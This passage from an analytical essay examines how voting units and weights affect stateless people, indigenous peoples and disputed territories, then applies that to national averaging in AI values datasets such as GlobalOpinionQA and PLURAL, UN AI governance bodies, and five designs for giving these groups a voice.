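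Defenders of states can answer that recognition keeps out puppet governments. Between 1976 and 1981 South Africa declared four "homelands" independent and took South African citizenship from the Black people it assigned to them. No UN member other than South Africa recognized them. If every territory with its own administration had a vote, the apartheid government could have gained four votes. This is a good reason to examine how a polity was formed and who controls it, but not a reason to exclude Taiwan, whose voters choose their own government.

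### Equal weight for every person

An equal vote for every person would end omission, if the organizers could reach everyone, as well as misattribution and division.

But a small people can still lose every vote on its own land or language. The indigenous people in the opening example are 1.71% of that world's 117 million inhabitants. They can decide a vote when everyone else is almost evenly split, but they may have few allies in a vote on whether to mine their land. To outvote everyone else, each of them would need more than 57.5 times the weight of an outsider.

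In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) would let the weight of each person's vote vary with how much the decision affects them. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass.

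This would help a people defend its land, but somebody would have to measure the stakes. Angell and Huseby say this requires knowing how many of a person's interests are involved, how important they are to her and how far the decision affects them. In a vote on a mine, its workers and investors would claim large stakes too, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. In *Defining the demos* (2012), Ben Saunders suggests the simpler approach of limiting what a group may decide instead of changing who decides. The world's voters would then not need to weigh the mine, because they would have no right to dispose of the land.

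### Group representation and divided groups

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that treating citizens as identical favours those whose habits and experience already set the standard. According to For Work / Against Work, a site that summarizes books, she argued for a principle of group representation. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she proposed that oppressed groups should get public money to organize, and that officials should have to show that they had considered these groups' proposals. She also proposed giving the groups a veto over policies that affect them directly, with land use on Native American reservations as one example. She did not extend these rights to every interest group.

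In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young argues that claims based on a group's position often help a democracy reach just decisions. People who have lived through a policy's effects know things the majority does not. This supports giving a stateless or indigenous delegation a right to speak even if its votes could never change the result.

One objection is that groups are internally divided, so a delegate may speak only for the most powerful members. Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Weighting the pueblo by its membership roll would therefore have left out the children of Julia Martinez, a member who had married an outsider. She challenged the rule, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she could not sue the tribe over it in federal court.

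Young replied in later work that members of a group share a perspective, meaning similar experiences and questions, without sharing interests or opinions. A shared perspective is a better reason to give the group a seat in the discussion than to let one delegate cast the whole group's vote. States are also internally divided, and on a larger scale, since China's single delegation speaks for 1.4 billion people who surely disagree about much. Internal division is therefore a reason to require elections or several delegates, but not a reason to favor states over other groups.

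*Politics of Difference and Nationalism* criticizes Young from the opposite direction. It argues that her plan for peoples to govern together in a democratic federation would work only if weaker nations also had a right to non-interference.

### Splitting one unit into ten

If groups as well as states become units with equal votes, some will gain votes by dividing. If state A in the opening example, with 100 million people, split into ten units of 10 million, its people would have ten votes instead of one, while B and C would still have one each.

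| Rule | A's share undivided | A's share as ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 33.3% | 83.3% (10 of 12 votes) |
| Square root of population | 70.6% | 88.4% |
| Population | 90.1% | 90.1% |

Under equal votes, B and C fall from a third each to a twelfth each, although their populations have not changed. The square-root rule, which Poland proposed for the Council of the EU in 2007, reduces the gain from splitting but does not remove it. Units can gain weight by splitting under any rule that gives small units more weight per person, and by merging under any rule that gives them less. Only weight in strict proportion to population removes both incentives.

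In 1944 the Soviet Union asked for a UN seat for each of its 16 republics and ended up with three seats. If each people had an equal vote, a people with ten clans might likewise call itself ten peoples. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Equal votes for groups therefore require someone to decide which groups count, and anyone with the power to reject the ten clans' claim could also reject a genuine people's.

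One way to limit the damage is to take a new unit's weight from the states where its members live. A's ten units would then have a tenth of a vote each. The indigenous people would keep the 2.17% they already nominally had, but their own delegate would cast it.

### Counting a people twice

Adding a people as a separate unit counts its members twice if they also remain in their states' totals. The table shows the effect under population weighting, using the 111 million people whom the three states recognize.

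| | No unit of its own | Added, still in state totals | Moved out of state totals | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.09% | 88.50% | 88.74% | 89.41% |
| B | 9.01% | 8.85% | 8.56% | 8.78% |
| C | 0.90% | 0.88% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| Indigenous people's unit | 0 | 1.77% | 1.80% | 0.90% |
| People in the total | 111 million | 113 million | 111 million | 111 million |

Double counting gives each member twice the weight of anyone else, partly by reducing the share of C, where none of them live. Moving them out of the state totals corrects this, but A's government, which still makes their laws, would then have less reason to consider them when it votes. Counting half of each member's weight in each place, as one could for dual citizens, reflects that most of them belong to both communities. This resembles a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which Angell and Huseby reject, to give everyone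 the same total voting power to divide among the places where they have interests.

Double counting is a much larger problem when every seat has an equal vote. The indigenous people's new seat would give 2 million people a quarter of all votes, and removing them from A's and B's populations would not change A's or B's votes. A seat without a vote avoids the problem entirely, because hearing from the same people twice does not distort a vote total.

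### Extra weight as a remedy

A group might sometimes deserve more weight than its numbers give it. Conquest, expulsion or planned settlement can turn a people into a minority on its own land, and weighting by population then rewards whoever did it. Extra weight is a fitting remedy if the people lost political power this way and has not regained it, but if it lost land or money, returning them is better. The extra weight should end when the people regains self-government, because otherwise it becomes a privilege.

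Being a permanent minority can justify special treatment even without a past wrong. Abizadeh considers five arguments for having borders and finds that only the protection of minorities could justify letting a community close its borders without consulting outsiders, and then only in limited circumstances, because members of a permanent minority may never be able to see the laws as their own. This argument does not cover every group that is often outvoted. A party with unpopular opinions can try to persuade people, but a people of 2 million cannot persuade 115 million others to adopt its language.

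Even so, extra votes are a clumsy remedy. Doubling each member's weight in the opening example would raise the indigenous people's share from 1.71% to only 3.36%. Giving them enough votes to win on questions about their land would also let them decide every other question. A veto like Young's, limited to their land, language and institutions, protects them more and takes less power from other people. It needs an exception for decisions that seriously harm outsiders, such as damming a river that other communities drink from.

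### Which losses each argument can answer

| Argument | Omission | Misattribution | Dilution | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | Yes | Yes | Only if votes follow stakes | Yes, because people vote across borders |
| Everyone subject to a rule | Yes, for rules that states enforce | Only where a government rules people without their consent | No | No |
| Peoples | Only for stateless people who belong to a people | Yes | Yes, on the people's own affairs | Yes, with one delegation for all its members |
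| States | No | Only if existing states admit the polity | Only for small states | No |

An abandoned child whose parents are unknown may belong to no people that could claim self-determination, so her claim has to rest on being affected by decisions or subject to them. The Sámi can already vote as citizens, but they lack control over their own affairs across the four states where they live. Only the argument for peoples directly supports a claim to that control. Taiwan can use that argument too, and it can also appeal to the case for states because it already does what a government has to do.

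## Who is missing from AI values data and AI governance bodies

AI value-setting means deciding which values, rules and priorities AI systems follow. Stateless people, indigenous peoples and the inhabitants of disputed territories may have good claims to a say in it, but most of the data researchers use about the world's values is sorted by country.

Some AI values data comes from opinion surveys. Researchers put the same questions to an AI model and compare its answers with people's. Other data comes from ratings, in which people pick the answer they prefer from several that a model has given, so that developers can train the model to give more answers like it. In both cases, researchers usually choose some countries, recruit people in each, group the answers by country and often average them. Any of these steps can leave out a people without its own country.

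### From answers to a national average

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA at the AI company Anthropic. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question and country, they calculated:

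share choosing an option = respondents in the country who chose it ÷ respondents in the country who answered

They then compared these shares with the probabilities a model gave the same options. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and rises as they diverge. The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

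The formula dilutes small groups. In state B of the opening example, the indigenous people are 5% of the counted population. If 80% of B's other inhabitants support a mine but only 10% of the indigenous people do, national support is 76.5%. A model that gives 76.5% matches B perfectly but is 66.5 percentage points above the level of support among the indigenous people.

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides disagreement within countries. Naming a country in the prompt can also make a model overstate agreement within that country. When they asked the model how someone from Russia would answer, it gave a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russian respondents held.

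The published GlobalOpinionQA dataset contains each survey question, its answer options, the source survey and each country's percentages, according to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023). It has no records of individual respondents, so researchers cannot use it to calculate separate results for noncitizens or indigenous people.

The original surveys record more about respondents. The World Values Survey asks which ethnic group they belong to, using a separate list for each country, and the answers could identify some indigenous respondents. It also asks whether they are citizens of the country where they live, but this does not identify stateless people, because they and foreign nationals would both answer no.

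### Four datasets compared

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records what people preferred in conversations with AI models. Community Alignment does the same on a larger scale, with 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes this dataset and a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries.

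*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to generate examples from people's survey answers, without anyone rating them. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The models were given the answers of 2,000 respondents. For each person, they wrote imaginary requests for advice, each with one reply the person would probably like and one the person would probably reject. Five examples per person on each of 41 groups of questions would make 410,000, but the paper gives a total of roughly 500,000.

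| | GlobalOpinionQA | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 131 in a later version | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Participants | Respondents to existing surveys | 1,500 | About 3,500 raters | 2,000 respondents to an existing survey |
| Recruitment | By the survey organizations | Online platform | Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Selected by sex, age and education |
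| Language of the data | English | English | Several | English |
| Personal details | None in the published file | Include ethnicity | Include age, gender and ethnicity | Include sex, age and education |

PRISM covers more countries than the other ratings-based dataset, but Agarwal and colleagues report that over 40% of its participants came from Britain and the United States and that more than 65% were white. Fewer than 900 people came from the other 73 countries, or about 12 from each. These figures do not show how many participants were indigenous or stateless.

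YouGov, a polling company, recruited the 15,000 people in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. It matched its samples to each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. It did not match them by citizenship or indigenous identity. Participants read the questions in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, depending on the country, so an indigenous person in Brazil who could not read Portuguese could not take part.

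Including people in the sample is not enough if none of the answers they can choose from reflects their views. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included an answer expressing traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. They used that method to build Community Alignment, which improves on PRISM for anyone whose values differ from the models' usual ones. But "traditional" is a very broad category, and an answer that fits it may not reflect what a particular indigenous people thinks about its land.

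### How the surveys label disputed territories

The World Values Survey and Pew both report Taiwanese answers separately from China's, whereas the UN treats Taiwan as a Chinese province. Pew uses the name "Taiwan", while the World Values Survey uses "Taiwan ROC" (Republic of China). The World Values Survey also lists Hong Kong as "Hong Kong SAR" (special administrative region).

GlobalOpinionQA keeps each survey's own labels, so Taiwan appears under two names, and a program that groups answers by name can count it as two places. South Korea also appears under two names, so the cause is inconsistent labeling rather than politics. But matching the data to a list of UN members would drop Taiwan, as it does with population tables.

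Palestinians appear in GlobalOpinionQA as "Palest. ter.", for Palestinian territories. Their answers come only from Pew, because the seventh wave of the World Values Survey had no Palestinian sample. Because the label is separate, the data show differences between Palestinians and Israelis that a combined figure would hide. In the published data, *llm global opinions*, 96% of Palestinian respondents wanted the United States to withdraw its troops from Iraq as soon as possible, compared with 37% of Israelis. But the label refers to a place, so any Palestinian refugees whom interviewers reached in Lebanon or Jordan count under those countries.

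Pew adds a note to some country labels, such as "China (Non-national sample)" or "India (Non-national sample)", when the sample does not represent the whole country, often because most of the interviews took place in cities. If a researcher deletes the words in brackets, city dwellers' answers are presented as the national view. This is a particular problem for indigenous peoples who live mainly in the countryside.

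### Choosing 20 countries for PLURAL

To get a culturally diverse set of countries, Agarwal and colleagues used a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which sorts countries into eight cultural groups by how people there answered surveys. Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe were already in the study. The researchers chose the other 15 countries one at a time, each from the group with the fewest countries in the study so far, breaking ties between groups at random.

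| Cultural group | At the start | After 4 draws | After 11 draws | After 15 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Catholic Europe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Confucian | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| English-speaking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Latin America | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protestant Europe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| West and South Asia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 16 | 20 |

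The rule gives every cultural group two or three countries, as intended. But it can only draw places that have a country label in the survey. Taiwan and Hong Kong have one, so either could have been drawn instead of China. Palestine, the Kurds, the Sámi and the Rohingya could not have been drawn because they have no label.

These peoples might still be present as residents of the 20 countries drawn, but the draw happened to leave out all four countries where most Kurds live, as well as Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand and Myanmar, where most reported stateless people live. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same method could cover all 92 countries and territories. That would add more of the countries where these groups live, but a Rohingya respondent would still count as a resident of Bangladesh or Myanmar.

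PLURAL includes 100 people from each country, so one Icelander has more than 3,500 times the weight of one Indian. For small groups, the sample size itself is an obstacle. If a group makes up a proportion *p* of the population and the survey reaches everyone equally well, then:

chance that a sample of 100 includes nobody from the group ≈ (1 − *p*)^100

Indigenous people are about 5% of Canada's population, so a sample of 100 Canadians would almost certainly include some. Sámi are perhaps 0.3% of Sweden's population, so a Swedish sample of the same size has a 74% chance of including none.

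Agarwal and colleagues matched each sample to the national population by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which gives 24 categories of about four people each. They rejected finer divisions because these would leave too few people per category. This method is sound for describing a country, but it doesn't guarantee that a sample will include members of a small people.

The tests of PLURAL also used national targets. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a model for each of five countries and compared its answers with national scores from an older study of middle managers. Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. An indigenous evaluator in Brazil would therefore have had to judge by the values of Brazilians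 in general, even if her own people's values differed.

### What agreement with the average hides

A model can match a national average exactly and still be wrong about every group in the country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose a given option. A model that swaps the two figures gets the national result of 50% right but is off by 60 points for each group.

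The best recent measurement comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*. They had AI models predict the answers in GlobalOpinionQA for groups defined by age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity, then combined the groups into national predictions. They checked the group predictions against individual records from Pew and the World Values Survey. With one of the models, the average Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and actual answers was 27% larger for groups within countries (0.267) than for countries (0.211).

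Part of this difference is probably noise, because small groups have few respondents and their recorded percentages are unreliable. With ten respondents and two possible answers, even a perfect prediction would typically miss by about 0.1. Countries with accurate national predictions tended to have accurate group predictions (correlation 0.80). National agreement is therefore useful evidence about the groups, but it overstates how well a model predicts their answers.

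Small groups do not always fare worst. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups, and their national predictions were better when they weighted groups equally than when they weighted them by population. They do not know why, and they warn that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness.

The method cannot show how well the models predict the views of stateless people, because citizenship is not one of the characteristics it uses. Some of the ethnic groups may be indigenous peoples, but the averages combine them with the other groups. The check covers only 79% of the groups, because 17 countries have no public individual records.

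The method can also remove minorities before making any prediction. It first lists every combination of characteristics that national statistics allow, then uses an AI model to delete the implausible ones. The model deleted nearly half of the 1.78 million combinations. Many were probably absurd, but Wu and colleagues admit that this step can exclude real minorities. For example, a model might never have encountered a small religious community within an indigenous people.

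Disagreement within countries is also common. In 56.8% of the cases Wu and colleagues examined, no answer had more than 60% support within the country. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within each of the five countries they studied, and the models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. These results show that a national average is a poor summary of a population, but they do not show what any indigenous or stateless group prefers.

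### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting to discuss policy.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Candidates applied through an open call. The Secretary-General then proposed a list of members, taking into account expertise, regional and gender balance, and government nominations. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

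These rules allow indigenous and stateless scientists to serve but reserve no places for either group, whereas the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues has seats for indigenous nominees. The panel may also have no more than two members of the same nationality. Like PLURAL's rule, this limit measures diversity by nationality. It would exclude a Cree expert with Canadian citizenship if two other Canadians were already on the list, even if neither was indigenous.

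The resolution scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and opened it to governments and "relevant stakeholders", a category that includes companies, universities and campaign groups. Indigenous governments have no separate status there, so they must take part as stakeholders, although many object to being treated like NGOs. People from Taiwan may have trouble entering the building, because the UN has often refused to accept Taiwanese passports as identification.

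These rules did not guarantee indigenous or stateless people a place on the programme in Geneva. Speakers from either group could still be invited, so the rules alone don't establish who spoke. Governments also hold separate consultations to agree on priorities for AI governance. Stakeholders can contribute ideas, but only governments decide what goes into the agreed text.

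## Ways to give these groups a voice in setting AI values

Neither the main datasets on AI values nor the UN's AI bodies reserve anything for stateless people or indigenous peoples. A developer or international body that wanted to include them could do it in at least five ways. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, argues that it matters who takes part at which stage, which decisions their input covers and how that input changes the result. The five designs give different answers:

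| Design | Who chooses the participants | What they get | Loss it can repair | Tried for AI values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by location | A lottery, then local recruiters | An equal chance of a place | Omission, misattribution, division | No known trial |
| Oversampling small groups | Researchers | A reliable record of their views, at their population share | Omission | Not for these groups in the main datasets |
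| Reserved seats | The group, or whoever appoints for it | A voice, and perhaps a vote | Misattribution, division, some dilution | No known trial |
| Consent | A people's own institutions | A veto on matters that specially affect it | Dilution and division, on those matters | For language data, not for a model's values |
| Open complaints channel | Nobody, since anyone may write | An answer with reasons | Omission and misattribution, one case at a time | No known trial with power over developers |

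### Why a random sample misses stateless people

A random sample of the world's population can be drawn without a list of states, but it would usually include very few or no stateless people. As with PLURAL's national samples, the chance of including nobody from a group is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the group's share of the population and *n* is the sample size. The table applies this formula to a world of 8.2 billion people, using UNHCR's count of 4.5 million stateless people and an assumed higher figure of 15 million.

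| | 4.5 million stateless | 15 million stateless |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in a sample of 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes none | 58% | 16% |
| Chance that an assembly of 100 includes none | 95% | 83% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one | About 5,460 | About 1,640 |
| Sample needed for 200 on average | About 364,000 | About 109,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that interviewers reach stateless people as easily as anyone else.

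Indigenous people as a whole would be better represented. The ILO estimates that there are 476 million, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 58. But the sample would have a 98% chance of including none of the 180,000 or so Inuit, and would include at most a few members of almost any other single people.

### The Global Assembly's location lottery

In 2021 a group of civil society organizations held the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which chose places before it chose people. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*, and Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describe the steps:

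1. An algorithm drew 100 points on the world map. Points were more likely to fall where more people live, according to a NASA database, and a cap limited the number in very populous countries.
2. The organizers looked for a community organization near each point, such as a library or a faith group, to act as host.
3. Each host recruited four to six candidates within 200 kilometres of the point. The plan was to talk to people in the street and knock on doors, so that nobody needed a phone or a formal address.
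4. A second lottery picked one person for each point from 675 candidates, so that together they matched the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

The points fell in 48 UN member states and the Palestinian territories. China and India had 18 each, close to their shares of the world's population. Two points fell in Bangladesh and one each in Côte d'Ivoire, Myanmar and Thailand, the four countries where most reported stateless people live. The draw for PLURAL, the AI dataset built from 20 countries, had included none of the four. But the evaluation does not break down the members by citizenship, so there is no evidence that any of them was stateless.

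The lottery also depended on states more than it appears to have. NASA's best-known population grid spreads national census figures over a map. If the organizers used that grid, a community missing from the census would have had less chance of being assigned a point. Because the radius around each point was 200 kilometres, the member chosen for a point in a refugee camp could come from a city well outside the camp.

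Recruitment was less random than planned. Hosts were supposed to have at least two degrees of separation from the people they recruited, but Curato and colleagues found that some members were their hosts' friends or colleagues. Hosts had good reasons. The pandemic ruled out door-knocking in many places, some hosts thought approaching strangers was dangerous, and inviting strangers to a political event was hard in authoritarian countries. But recruiting through acquaintances favours people who already know a community organization, and isolated stateless people are less likely to know one.

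Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* records that 98 members took part, in 20 online sessions totalling 68 hours. Many had unreliable internet connections or, because the working language was English, depended on translators of uneven quality. Some saw the sessions as a class taught by experts. About a third had said beforehand that they did not think climate change was a global crisis, a share that matched the world's population, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. People can evidently have a place in an assembly without their views being discussed. The assembly presented its proposals at the UN climate conference in Glasgow but had little influence on the negotiations.

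The organizers' successor project, the Global Citizens' Assembly, held a second assembly, on food and climate, from January to March 2026. According to the project's *The Civic Assembly*, the organizers again used a location lottery, this time to choose 105 members. They capped the number from each country and UN region, required members from at least 60 countries, and slightly favoured the countries most vulnerable to climate change. One member was Abraham Jayariyu, who belongs to the Wayúu, an indigenous people in Colombia and Venezuela.

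Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that the members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support. An employee of the foundation that convenes the assembly wrote the article, so it is not an independent assessment. High overall support is also weak evidence that small groups agreed. Fifteen of the 105 members could have opposed every call, and only about six would have been indigenous if membership had matched the ILO's estimate. The organizers shared the results with policymakers in London in June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

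Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the subjects the project is meant to cover in future, but the project has not yet held an assembly on AI.

### Oversampling without extra weight

Pollsters who want to know what a small group thinks often interview more of its members than its share of the population would justify, then give those answers less weight in the overall result. Suppose researchers interview 1,000 people from the general population and 200 stateless people. If the 200 were a random sample of all stateless people, the margin of error for their answers would be about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to show whether most stateless people support a rule, unless opinion is closely divided.

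To calculate a world average, the researchers would reduce the weight of stateless respondents to match their actual share of the world's population, 0.055%. Each stateless respondent would count 1/364 as much as any other respondent. If half of everyone else supported a rule and no stateless person did, worldwide support would be 49.97% instead of 50%. Oversampling therefore helps only if the researchers publish the group's answers separately and somebody acts on them. An AI developer could, for example, compare a model's answers with those of the 200 stateless respondents and look into the largest differences.

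Finding the 200 stateless people by random sampling would be expensive because it would take about 364,000 interviews. Researchers would instead have to go where stateless people are known to live, such as the Rohingya camps in Bangladesh, and would miss those whom nobody has located. In the camps, they could select shelters at random instead of using the refugee register, which contains data people gave to get aid.

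Of the main datasets on AI values, Community Alignment comes closest to this design, because balancing raters by ethnicity can give a small group a larger share of the raters than it has of the population. But including stateless people or indigenous peoples was not one of the dataset's goals.

### Six equal seats

Reserved seats change the distribution of weight, sometimes drastically. Suppose a global council on AI values in the invented world gave one vote each to states A, B and C, territory D, the stateless people and the indigenous people.

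| | People | Share with six equal seats | Weight of one person, if a person in A has 1 | Share if oversampled and reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 16.7% | 1 | 85.47% |
| B | 10 million | 16.7% | 10 | 8.55% |
| C | 1 million | 16.7% | 100 | 0.85% |
| Territory D | 5 million | 16.7% | 20 | 4.27% |
| Stateless people | 1 million | 16.7% | 100 | 0.85% |
| Indigenous people | 2 million | 16.7% | 50, besides their weight in A or B | 1.71%, inside A and B |

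A stateless person would have 100 times the weight of a person in A. C's citizens would have the same advantage over A's, as they already do whenever states vote equally. Someone who defends one state, one vote therefore cannot object to the ratio alone. But four delegations representing 9 million people, less than 8% of the population, could outvote the other two on every question. Seats with a right to speak but no vote would avoid this.

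It is also unclear who would fill the stateless people's seat. The Rohingya and the descendants of migrants in Côte d'Ivoire share little except their lack of a nationality, and they have no joint institution to choose a delegate. If UNHCR appointed one, stateless people would again have a spokesman they had not authorized. Indigenous peoples are better prepared, since they already nominate members of the Permanent Forum by region, but a single delegate for all of them would face the same doubts on a larger scale.

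### Consent and control over data

Some decisions about AI affect one people far more than anyone else, such as whether to train a speech system on recordings of its language or build a chatbot that imitates its elders. A consent rule would ask developers to seek that people's free, prior and informed consent, as the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples asks states to do.

The closest working examples come from indigenous data sovereignty. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on finding indigenous knowledge in academic texts, defines this as the inherent right of indigenous communities to govern the collection, access and use of data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes this right, set out the CARE principles:

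- Collective benefit: the community should gain from the use of its data.
- Authority to control: the community decides who may use the data and for what.
- Responsibility: users must show how their work supports the community.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of indigenous languages in North America, has strict rules against unauthorized data mining. *IKTRACE* reports that the project once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) reports that the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which keeps data on missing and murdered indigenous people, gives access only to applicants who can show that they will handle the data responsibly and in keeping with indigenous values.

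Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further and built its own technology. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to develop Māori speech recognition. It did not publish the recordings as open data. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires that any use benefit Māori. *The urban right to AI* (2026) credits the wider Māori data sovereignty movement with establishing principles for using data and sharing the benefits.

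Unlike a share in a global vote, this kind of control lets Te Hiku refuse to hand over its recordings whatever the rest of the world wants. But it gives Te Hiku no say in what a general chatbot treats as harmful, private or polite, and it cannot stop developers from using Māori speech they find elsewhere. Te Hiku criticized OpenAI for training Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on Māori recordings from the web. Withholding data can also harm a people, because a model may then use their language badly or describe them mainly through outsiders' writing.

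Consent over a model's values is still only a proposal. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that the communities most harmed by military AI should design and control a veto over it. Such a veto is easiest to justify when it covers a particular use in a particular place. A rule that a model should be honest, however, affects everyone, and it could not be adopted if each of the world's indigenous peoples could block it. Someone therefore has to decide which matters specially affect a people, and if developers decide, they have a reason to keep the list short.

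### A complaints channel open to anyone

The other designs all involve selecting people or recognizing groups, but anyone with something to report could make a complaint. A Rohingya refugee might complain that a chatbot describes her people as illegal immigrants, or a Sámi herder that it gives out wrong information about grazing rights. Complainants would not need a nationality, a representative or identity papers. They would not have to prove that they had complained only once, because repeating a complaint does not add to its merits.

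Unlike the League of Nations' petition system, a good complaints procedure for AI would let complainants respond to the developer's reply and learn the result. It would accept complaints in any language, give the developer a deadline, and publish the decision with reasons. An independent body would have to run it, because a developer judging complaints about its own model would be much like a government with a veto on the League's Council.

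A complaint cannot give a group any weight in the original decision, and it comes only after a model has caused offence or harm. People can also complain only about problems they notice, and an official who uses AI to assess a stateless person's application may never tell her. Even so, this is probably the cheapest of the five designs and the only one that could help an abandoned child without anyone deciding which people she belongs to, since an adult could complain for her.

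### Colonial values and common standards

All these designs assume the aim is to include more people in a common process, but some critics think the process itself is the problem. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) argues that colonial powers treated their own morality as universal and suppressed other moral traditions, and that an AI company repeats this if it treats Western ethics as correct everywhere. The paper calls for three kinds of openness: models that others can adapt, development that involves the public, and room for forms of knowledge that Western institutions have excluded.

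Varshney's example is UlizaLlama, a model that the organization Jacaranda Health adapted for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Swahili. A community with its own model does not have to win a global vote on how that model should behave, but it needs engineers, money and a good deal of text in its language, which many small peoples lack. The community also has no control over how other people's models portray it.

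Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object to adding up preferences at all, because inequality shapes what people come to prefer and whose knowledge AI systems can record. They also warn that treating "Indigenous communities" as a fixed unit of preference would hide disagreements within them. They would give more authority to people who bear more of the risks of AI, such as poorly paid content moderators and speakers of marginalized languages. Their proposal helps identify whom to consult but doesn't provide a way to decide when those people disagree. Some form of voting or bargaining then seems unavoidable.

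Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people's preferences, even when sincere and widely shared, often damage societies, so AI should have a "non-negotiable floor" that no group can vote away. A model should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Groups could still shape its language, its conventions and its many choices between legitimate values that respect the floor.

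People who always lose votes have the most to gain from rules that do not depend on votes. If the majority in Rakhine preferred a chatbot that denied the history of the Rohingya, a minimum standard of accuracy would forbid it, while a model trained on local preferences might comply. A rule that models must be lawful is more awkward for stateless people, since nationality laws often made them stateless. Kazeev and Phan say they do not think every statute is just, and they mainly want models to refuse to help with things like bribery and fabricated evidence. But they would let developers obey laws that require a model to leave something out, provided that the model discloses the omission as far as the law allows. A government could use that exception to stop models from mentioning a people it wanted forgotten.

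Another objection is that even the floor depends on culture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which reanalyses the PRISM conversations, concludes that nearly everyone seems to value truthfulness but that people disagree about what makes a claim true. Benchmarks can test whether a model knows a vaccination rate, but they cannot settle whether Taiwan is part of China or who counts as indigenous in India. On such questions, a floor can require at most an accurate account of the disagreement.

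The two positions conflict less than they seem to if the floor is narrow. The decolonial argument is strongest on questions such as how to treat elders or who may share sacred knowledge, where there is no good reason to treat one company's answer as universal. It is a much weaker argument for letting a local majority decide whether its neighbours exist.

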